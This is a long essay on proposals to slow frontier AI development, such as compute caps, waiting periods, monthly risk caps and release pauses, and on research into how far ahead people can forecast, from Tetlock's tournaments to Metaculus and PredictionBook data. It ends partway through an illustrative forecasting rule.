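The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, wants a much sharper slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes the group's preferred plan. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. China's progress would then set the speed, regardless of how well anyone understood the consequences.

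AI Futures Project's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* describes how the United States might slow its own companies. It starts with a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Longer-lasting rules would follow, which might, for example, require companies to use 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

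Such quotas are easy to cheat on if a company can label ordinary research as safety research. The proposed solution is to make companies publish their safety results and nearly all the code. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that pacing proposals generally move computing power into safety research but differ over whether to take it from customers or from capability research.

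Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, later reduced the idea to a single cap, which would limit capability research to 15% of a company's computing power. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips, classify each as capability work or other work, and publish the share of computing power each category uses. An independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research would have to cut that amount by more than three quarters. They present the cap as a way to gain time for a more durable agreement, and estimate that it would gain about a year.

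The AI Futures Project's options also include a longer waiting period, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The project's authors think the best rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with access to a company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent AI takeover, and the government might cap that chance at 1% a month. The authors concede that this is an enormous risk by aviation standards. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. They chose 1% because they doubt that the United States could get much lower on its own while staying ahead of China.

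An international agreement could allow more time, but the pressure to break it would grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of the group's plan for a global slowdown. Under that plan, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Chips and banned algorithms would pile up during the slowdown like dry tinder. A single project that secretly used them might reach superintelligence within a week, far too fast for anyone to forecast or steer, even if the agreement had kept change forecastable for the previous ten years.

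### Slowing the release instead

A company can also finish a model on schedule but slow its deployment. In a staged release, it widens access gradually while watching for problems. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing smaller versions first and the full one about nine months later. A company can also restrict a model to vetted users or hold it back until its safeguards improve.

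By 2026 the American government was making some of these decisions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks. Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar. These restrictions slowed deployment, but the government published few rules for them, so a hospital or insurer could not have predicted when it would get access.

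Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up. The pause lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests.

Slowing deployment affects society more directly than slowing research does, but it can also make the future harder to foresee. If Anthropic holds a model back from the public for three months but may use it for its own research after 14 days, work on the next generation will be under way before any employer has tried the current one. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, the public would usually get a model before the company used it to build a better one. Society would have more time to respond, and economists would have some evidence about layoffs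 before the next model arrived. Giving vetted users early access is a partial substitute. Security specialists can use the model to repair software before attackers get it, but their work cannot show how it will affect the jobs of insurance claims handlers.

A few measures would slow the social change itself. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, suggests, among other measures, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job. He would accept some economic inefficiency to slow job losses. He wants faster change in medicine, where drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he fears that regulators will hold back the treatments that AI makes possible. The criterion in its plain form does not distinguish between the two kinds of change, so the rapid arrival of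 many new drugs could violate it as easily as mass layoffs.

### What better forecasts would change

If forecasters became twice as good at foreseeing the effects of AI, *H* would rise and the criterion would allow faster AI-driven change. Most of the actual proposals would not allow faster change as a result, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Proposal | What it slows | What sets the speed | Who decides | Who checks |
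|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | A stop of at least six months | Laboratories, or else governments | Left open |
| OpenAI's 2023 suggestion | Growth in frontier capability | An unspecified yearly rate | Leading developers | A new international body |
| Adaptive limit, 2023 | Growth in training runs | 58% a year | Left open | Left open |
| Employee letter, July 2026 | Automated AI development, if necessary | Left open | Left open | Tools that do not exist yet |
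| Proposed legal waiting period | Use of new models in AI research | 60 to 90 days, or longer | A qualified agency | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of its new models in AI research | 14 days | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators |
| Proposed capability thresholds | Training and deployment | Progress in safety and security | Government | Government or licensed testers |
| Cap on capability research | Computing power for that research | 15% of the company's total | Companies, perhaps later the law | An independent auditor |
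| Cap on monthly risk | Any work that is too risky | 1% a month | Government | Outside risk assessors |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic | Anyone can see a release |

A fixed number doesn't change with what forecasters learn unless someone revises it. The agency in Amodei's proposal could lengthen the waiting period after an alarming forecast, but it would not have to. Time for public deliberation is part of *L*, so a rule that provides only for deliberation also doesn't account for how far ahead people can forecast.

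The cap on monthly risk is the clearest exception. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put the risk of a company's plans at 0.2%, 0.7% and 3% a month. The average is 1.3%, and the company has to change its plans. If better evidence convinces the most pessimistic assessor that the risk is 0.6%, the average falls to 0.5% and the work can go ahead. But better evidence could instead persuade the other two that they had been too optimistic, and better forecasting would then slow AI down, whereas under the criterion a longer horizon always permits more speed.

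Forecasts also affect when the slowing should start. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing makes sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members' median dates for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to begin at once, partly because their forecasts differed. Amodei's fear about the hijacked internet also came with a date, and his case for slowing down immediately would be weaker if people had good reason to expect that danger in ten years instead of one.

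In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to track and forecast its risks, and the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. The proposals of 2026 mostly concern the ability to hold back, and safety progress is the usual reason for easing restraint. The forecasts they do rely on are about catastrophes or AI capabilities. None of the proposals would allow faster deployment because economists had become better at predicting effects such as layoffs.

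### Too small, or too convenient

Critics who think that AI may kill everyone consider Anthropic's steps far too small. Häggström objects especially that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days only if its competitors do the same. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only days. The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years.

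Amodei replies that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He calls the six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the delay set Anthropic back that much. In the comments on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Others answered that moving so many researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice, and that an employee would probably reveal it if the pause were a sham. Investors did not seem alarmed,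 and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading laboratory halt its capability research on its own, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Being free to resume limits how far the laboratory could fall behind a rival, which weakens Amodei's argument against going first. The laboratory could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would still have to judge whether others had followed, and if it were eager to resume, it might conclude too soon that they had not.

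The opposite suspicion is that the proposals suit Anthropic too well. Amodei acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not think the industry should police itself. In a shorter companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's worries were not enough to make Anthropic delay its stock market listing. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators invited in by a company lack that backing.

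The November proposals answer part of Karpf's September criticism. They would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small competitors would avoid the cost. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted lenient rules for itself would be unlikely to ask for those terms. But until Congress passes such a law, Karpf's point about penalties still holds, because Anthropic can end its own experiments at any time.

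Some rules are easier for companies or governments to manipulate than others. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would pressure risk assessors to call their models safe, and that a hostile government could use the same assessments to punish a company it disliked. A cap on computing power applies equally to every company, and auditors can check it against records. The forecasting-horizon criterion would be easier to manipulate than risk assessments or a computing cap, because a company that wanted to go faster could dispute both the forecasts and how long society needs to respond.

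## Forecasting tournaments and how accuracy falls with time

Some of the best evidence on how far ahead people can forecast comes from world politics. Since the 1980s, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have asked experts and volunteers to estimate the probabilities of election results, wars and recessions, then scored the estimates against what happened. Most of the questions ran for a few months or a few years. A small set ran for 25 years, and forecasters did better on these than Tetlock's reputation as a critic of experts would suggest.

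### Experts and chimpanzees

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser describes the questions. Each expert made predictions about four countries, two inside their specialty and two outside it. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Tetlock could compare the experts with blind guessing, which would give each answer a one-third probability, and with statistical rules.

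In Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts had trouble beating base rates (the past frequencies of events) when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They also struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields, and everyone's accuracy fell as the events got further away. The book became famous for supposedly showing that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say that it did not show this, and that it had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond three to five years.

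Tetlock himself had encouraged the gloomier reading by writing, in a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". That is true, but the decline was small. By the scores that Muehlhauser reproduces, the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and about 16 points for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Non-experts' calibration was slightly better for the longer-range forecasts.

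How far ahead these experts could forecast depends almost entirely on the baseline used for comparison. They still did somewhat better than blind guessing at three to five years. But AI Impacts reports that extending each country's current trend beat all the human forecasters, so they showed no skill at any range against that baseline.

The experts also had little reason to try hard. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that they had no public contest to win, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would take part. The paper describes the study as a test of typical performance, not of the best people can do.

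### The intelligence tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, funded a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of the project's volunteers over the first two years. One of the 199 questions asked whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011. The volunteers' average Brier score was 0.30, and guessing would have scored 0.53. IARPA added up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so on the usual scale the volunteers scored 0.15. That is slightly better than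 the 0.16 a perfectly calibrated person would score by always saying 80%.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to measure what improved accuracy. Training in probability improved it by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets instead of alone. The largest gain, about 35% over a plain average, came from combining forecasts in a better way. If five people each say 70% but for different reasons, the group knows more than any one member, so the combined forecast should be above 70%. The project's formula averaged the forecasts as odds, then raised the result to a power. With a power of 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, or about 84%.

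Superforecasters were more accurate than trained teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that, compared with untrained people working alone, trained teams had an average Brier score 28% lower and superforecasters had one 51% lower. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. The project put them in elite teams, so their scores reflect the help of strong teammates as well as their own talent.

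A more dramatic claim is that such amateurs were 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced this claim to a comparison between the project's best formula for combining forecasts and a prediction market open only to analysts. The researchers had picked that formula afterwards, from about twenty methods. When the volunteers and the analysts both used prediction markets, they did about equally well. At least part of the 30% therefore came from how the project combined its forecasts, which a government could copy without replacing its analysts.

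All these gains were on questions about the near future. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. Muehlhauser reproduces an unpublished chart from the project that shows how well forecasts made at different times separated events that happened from events that did not. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days.

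For this kind of question, ordinary volunteers had a forecasting horizon of about a year, and superforecasters had a longer one that the tournament was too short to measure. The imaginary city of insurers needs three years to retrain its workers, so it could not rely on either result. IARPA also avoided questions with obvious answers, choosing ones for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%. People can presumably forecast further ahead on easier questions, which may be why forecasts on some public forecasting websites are no worse for questions that take longer to resolve.

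### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Alongside the main study for his 2005 book, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 to make some much longer-range forecasts. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and the 2024 paper reports the results.

Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, since the outcomes change slowly. They left out countries such as Iceland, whose nuclear future anyone could predict. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in the second group as experts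 on borders.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. None of the other candidate countries did. One participant had written in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. The researchers also counted nine border changes, including South Sudan's secession and Russia's conflicts with Georgia and Ukraine.

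The table gives average Brier scores. "Base rate" is the score for always forecasting the share of cases that did change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
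| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three distances, experts on nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. When experts put a candidate's chance above 50%, it was a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. On borders, expertise made no clear difference, with experts scoring 0.097 and non-experts 0.092.

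Tetlock and colleagues fitted straight lines to the scores. For non-experts, the lines are approximately

nuclear proliferation: 0.03 + 0.002 × *t*

borders: 0.03 + 0.005 × *t*

where *t* is the number of years ahead. At 25 years, the fitted errors are about 0.08 for proliferation and 0.155 for borders. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.10 and 0.17. The forecasters therefore still beat this baseline after a quarter of a century, even though it had the benefit of hindsight. By that standard, their forecasting horizon on both subjects was at least 25 years.

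The rising error also exaggerates how much skill they lost. If a share *p* of cases change, always forecasting *p* gives an average score of

*p* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*) × *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The base-rate score grows as *p*, the share of countries that change, rises towards 50%. More countries change in 25 years than in five, so part of the extra error in longer forecasts comes from the questions being more uncertain. The base-rate score rose by about 0.004 a year on both subjects. On proliferation, the forecasters' error rose only half as fast, so their advantage over the base rate grew as they forecast further ahead. On borders, their error rose slightly faster than the base-rate score, and their advantage shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25.

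On nuclear proliferation, non-experts scored worse than the baseline at five years, though they beat it at 25. Only one of the 42 five-year forecasts concerned a country that went nuclear within that time, so forecasters had little chance to gain by correctly predicting proliferation, and every false alarm worsened their score. A regulator who tested only five-year forecasts might have concluded that these people had no useful foresight.

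A forecast can beat the baseline at 25 years and still be too weak to act on. The experts had given an average probability of change of 37% for borders that did change within 25 years and 14% for borders that did not. A foreign ministry could use such numbers to decide which regions to watch, but they would be a poor basis for deciding where to send troops.

### Easy questions in a quiet period

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had few forecasters, a crude definition of expertise and a rushed schedule, with about a minute for each country. They attribute any long-range skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". How far ahead the forecasts were and the forecasters' expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in the scores.

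The number of forecasts also makes the sample look larger than it was. The nuclear results include thousands of judgments, but every success depended on three countries, and Pakistan's tests came in response to India's. If Pakistan had not tested, or Iran had built a bomb, the scores for many forecasts would have changed at once. The experts' advantage remained when the researchers recoded Iran as a nuclear power from 2008.

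The probability scale was coarse as well. People could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of judgments were zero. Such rounding hardly affects the Brier score. If a forecaster rounds a 4% chance to zero and the event happens, the score worsens only from 0.92 to 1. But the rounding could matter to a government, which might prepare for a 4% chance that a neighbor will acquire nuclear weapons but would have no reason to if the forecast were zero.

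A similar problem affects forecasts of rare disasters. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that someone would see a catastrophe coming. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score for such risks, because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

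### Why evidence beyond ten years is so thin

Few other studies can confirm or contradict these results. Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead, to learn how much a charitable funder should rely on its own long-range forecasts, but he found little he could use.

Many old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use sometime between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't define "reliable". Even precise forecasts can be hard to check decades later. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources found for checking it counted only people aged 15 and over.

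Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who was 50% confident in them and a terrible one for someone who was 90% confident. The old studies usually didn't include a baseline either, such as a simple poll or the existing trend, so nobody can tell whether the correct forecasts were difficult or obvious. Many forecasters had little reason to be careful, because no one planned to check their answers.

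Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, which had further problems because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, forecasters had predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The study also assigned a date to the prediction that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, although that forecast didn't predict when fusion would become one.

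A better experiment is easy to design but slow to run. Researchers would have to collect precise probabilities on many subjects, record a baseline for each and wait for the outcomes. If they began now, they would have their first ten-year results at the end of 2036. Governments that want to apply the forecasting-horizon criterion to AI before then would have to infer long-range accuracy from short-range results, or rely on a few dozen people's opinions about borders and nuclear weapons.

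### From slow variables to AI

The 25-year study counted a variable as slow only if it changed in no more than 25% of cases over that period. AI-driven change can be much faster. Suppose 12% of the insurers in the imaginary city hand their claims over to AI each year. A one-year forecast of that market would then cover as much change as the 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation did. The 25-year horizon therefore doesn't apply to the city, though the city's horizon could still be longer than one year, because the nuclear forecasters were still beating their baseline when the study ended.

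Accelerating change might be harder to forecast than change that is fast but steady. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of events is itself unstable, though they have not tested this. Their best forecasters came closest to treating risk as constant, so that a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. That approach worked well between 1997 and 2022, but it would work badly for a technology that spreads faster every year. For example, an insurer with a 4% chance of adopting AI this year has about an 18% chance of adopting it within five years if the yearly chance stays the same, and about an 82% chance if the yearly chance doubles each year.

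One advantage of fast change is that forecasters find out sooner whether they were right. Predictions about software sales can be scored every quarter, while those about nuclear proliferation may take 25 years. Rapid change can also be regular, and then extending the trend works well. AI could therefore be easier to forecast than borders in some respects, but the tournaments cannot show whether it is, because almost none of their questions were about anything like AI. AI Impacts, which studied the Good Judgment Project to improve its own AI forecasts, concedes that the results do not directly show how predictable AI is.

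Expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons, but on borders experts did no better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because scientists understand what it takes to build a nuclear weapon much better than anyone understands what makes borders move. technicalities and colleagues likewise think that expert knowledge could matter a good deal in machine learning, although they put only 40% confidence in their conclusion. AI researchers may be better than outsiders at forecasting what the next models will be able to do. But whether insurers will then lay off their claims handlers is more like a question about borders, because it depends on managers, unions, courts and customers.

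## Whether a forecasting horizon can be measured

To apply the forecasting-horizon criterion, a regulator would first have to find out how far ahead people can forecast. Critics can fairly object that nobody has measured this for AI-driven change, and that perhaps nobody could. Researchers have measured forecasting horizons in a few other fields, but under conditions that mostly don't hold for AI.

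### Weather and economic growth

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which produces a range of possible outcomes. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) compared the centre's forecasts with climatology, the spread of weather that past records show for the same place and season. It defined the horizon as the point where the forecasts stop being significantly better than climatology. The horizon was 16 to 23 days for conditions at one place and moment, and considerably longer for averages over large areas or longer periods, so even the weather has no single horizon. The forecasts ran for only 32 days, so a year supplied plenty of forecasts and outcomes to compare.

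Economists know less about their own limits. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada study, points out that meteorologists rarely publish forecasts beyond their horizon, while little agreed information about such limits exists for economic variables. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, designed a statistical test to find them. It rests on the ratio

predictability = 1 − (average squared error of the forecasts) / (variance of the outcomes).

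The variance of a series is the average squared error from always forecasting its long-run average. Forecasts have no predictive value when they do no better than that. Breitung and Knüppel test for this point by starting with forecasts one quarter ahead and moving outward until they can no longer detect any information. Professional forecasts of economic growth in the G7 countries and the euro area were informative for only about two quarters ahead.

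The forecasting horizon for growth depends on how growth is defined. Earlier studies found a limit of about one quarter for growth since the previous quarter, four quarters for growth since the same quarter a year before, and six quarters for annual growth. A regulator who could choose the definition could therefore lengthen or shorten the horizon.

The test also assumes that outcomes vary around a stable average, which AI-driven change does not have. The share of insurance claims that software settles was close to zero for decades and may end up close to 100%, so its past mean is a poor baseline.

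### One set of forecasts, many horizons

niplav's study of two public forecasting websites is closer to what the criterion needs, because the questions cover politics, technology and daily life. Hobbyists post probabilities on both sites. niplav collected about 44,000 forecasts on 13,356 questions from PredictionBook and about 48,000 data points on 557 questions from Metaculus. The Metaculus points were successive values of the users' median forecast, with at most 101 for each question.

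niplav compared the scores in three ways. The comparison between forecasts pools all of them and checks whether those made further ahead scored worse. The comparison between questions averages the scores on each question, then compares questions that took a long time to resolve with questions that resolved quickly. The comparison within questions looks at early and late forecasts on the same question.

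To turn scores into a horizon, niplav fitted two curves in which the Brier score rises towards 0.25, the score for always saying 50%:

exponential: 0.25 × (1 − *b*ᵗ)

logistic: 0.25 / (1 + e^(*c* − *kt*))

Here *t* is the number of days ahead, and *b*, *c* and *k* are constants that the software fits to the data. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve reaches 0.24.

| Comparison | Metaculus, logistic | Metaculus, exponential | PredictionBook, logistic | PredictionBook, exponential |
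|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between forecasts | 3.6 years | 75 days | 18 years | Under a day |
| Between questions | 5 days | 9 days | 1 day | Under a day |
| Within questions, mean | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 4.4 years | 10²¹ years | 123 years |
| Within questions, median | 4.2 days | 4.6 days | 4.2 days | 4.6 days |

The longest of these horizons is about 80 billion times the age of the universe. Most of the disagreement comes from the fitted curves. In the pooled data, scores averaged 0.17 on Metaculus and 0.16 on PredictionBook and hardly changed with how far ahead the forecasts looked. Both curves must eventually reach 0.25, although a flat line at 0.16 never would, so the shape of the curve largely determines when it gets there. The exponential curve must also start from a perfect score of zero, and on PredictionBook it could fit the data only by rising steeply within hours. The 18-year horizon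 is an extrapolation, since no forecast in the PredictionBook data looked much more than ten years ahead and half looked less than four months ahead.

Across questions, the ones that took longer to resolve had slightly better scores. Neither curve can fall, so each fits such data best by jumping to 0.25 almost immediately, which is why the figures in the second row are all in days.

Within questions, forecasts on both sites got worse the further ahead they were made, as expected. The extremely large means came from a few questions with almost no decline. The medians, 4.2 and 4.6 days, look more reasonable but are no more reliable. niplav noticed that many of the fits had ended with identical constants, which are the fitting software's default starting values. For a typical question, the software had not adjusted these values at all, so the medians don't measure how far ahead people can forecast.

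niplav later repeated the analysis on 228,872 individual Metaculus forecasts. The logistic horizon between forecasts fell from 3.6 years to 638 days, and the exponential one rose from 75 days to 111. The two curves had disagreed by a factor of 18 and now disagreed by a factor of about 6, which suggests that more data would help. Before running the new analysis, niplav made 40 predictions about its results and scored slightly worse than someone who said 50% every time.

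### People choose the questions

Charles Dillon's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed an overlapping set of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts. Forecasts less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, and those more than five years ahead averaged 0.140 (lower is better). If this meant that people could predict the distant future better than the near future, the criterion would be very easy to satisfy.

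The more likely reason is that people ask different questions about the distant future. niplav suggests that they prefer slow, well-understood subjects such as population and climate, while their short-range questions are more often about markets and elections. In the imaginary city of insurers, forecasters might score 0.15 a week ahead and 0.22 three months ahead on whether a particular insurer will announce layoffs. On whether the city will still have more insurance clerks than bakers, they might score 0.02 a year ahead and 0.06 five years ahead. Accuracy falls with distance on both questions, but pooling them makes the long-range forecasts look more accurate, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

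Dillon's figures support this explanation. He also calculated the score the forecasters would have earned if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, which is lower when the probabilities are more extreme. This ideal score was 0.138 for forecasts under a year and 0.118 for those beyond five years. The gap between it and the real score barely changed, from 0.024 to 0.022. Almost all the improvement therefore came from questions on which people gave more extreme probabilities.

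Including only resolved questions creates another kind of selection. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can enter a dataset from 2020 only if the event has already happened or become impossible. The questions left out may well include the hardest ones.

Comparing forecasts within each question removes the difference in difficulty, but the regulator still learns only about questions that somebody wanted to ask. The forecasters are also self-selected. PredictionBook users who made a single forecast scored 0.245, already past niplav's cutoff of 0.24. The 76 users with more than 100 forecasts scored 0.153 and made 68% of all the forecasts, so a horizon measured from this website mostly describes how well those 76 people forecast.

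Dillon also found that events happened less often than people expected, especially at long range. His rough correction lowers a 60% forecast to 55% if it is made less than a year ahead and to 41% if it is made more than five years ahead, though he advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously. A regulator who relied on such forecasters would prepare for many changes that never happened.

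The measured horizon also depends on the choice of baseline. Dillon cites an estimate from late 2019 that 29% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus had resolved as yes. Always saying 29% would score 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21, which is much harder to beat than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A straight line fitted to niplav's larger dataset reaches 0.25 after 3.7 years but 0.21 after about two.

### Were the AI forecasts near chance?

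In 2023, critics noticed that the median forecast on Metaculus did much worse on AI than on other subjects. The table shows its average Brier score at different times before the outcome, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before the outcome | All subjects | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
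| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | No questions |

Taken literally, the last column gives a forecasting horizon of six months for AI. Over the full time the questions were open, the AI forecasts averaged 0.237, which critics called close to random.

Metaculus replied that the critics had used only one of its several AI categories. Across all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the median forecast scored 0.207. A forecast that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. On 88 questions with numerical answers, the median forecast scored 0.096, on a scale comparable to the Brier score. Treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely would have scored 0.172.

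The reply also argues that a score near 0.2 may only mean that the questions were hard. In a simulation of the 64 questions, perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

Metaculus was defending its own product, but it was right that 0.207 is better than chance. Beating chance is a low bar for the criterion, however. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in the disputed category resolved as yes, so always giving that probability would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the median forecast's 0.237. Treating all numerical values as equally likely is also a weak baseline for technologies that follow a trend.

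Neither side had enough long-range questions to establish a horizon. The one-year score for AI is based on only 13 questions. If scores on single questions typically vary by about 0.2, the average of 13 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.11, so the true figure could be anything from 0.14 to 0.36. On the same 13 questions, the forecast that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.107. The horizon was therefore either under a year or well over a year, depending on how Metaculus combined the same people's forecasts.

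### A candidate rule

A regulator would do better to choose the questions in advance. The following rule is an invented illustration of how that might work.

On 1 January 2027, a panel of forecasters receives a list of 40 indicators of AI-driven change, such as the share of insurance claims that software settles and the number of vacancies for junior lawyers. For each indicator the panel gives four ranges, for its value 6, 12, 24 and 36 months later. Each range should have an 80% chance of containing the true value. The forecasting horizon is the longest distance at which the panel passes two tests:

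1. Between 28 and 36 of the 40 outcomes fall inside the panel's ranges.
2. The panel's ranges score better on average than ranges that extend each indicator's past trend.

Suppose the results are as follows. An error ratio below 1 means that the panel beat the trend.

| Months ahead | Outcomes inside the range | Panel's error divided by the trend's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 of 40 | 0.80 | Pass |
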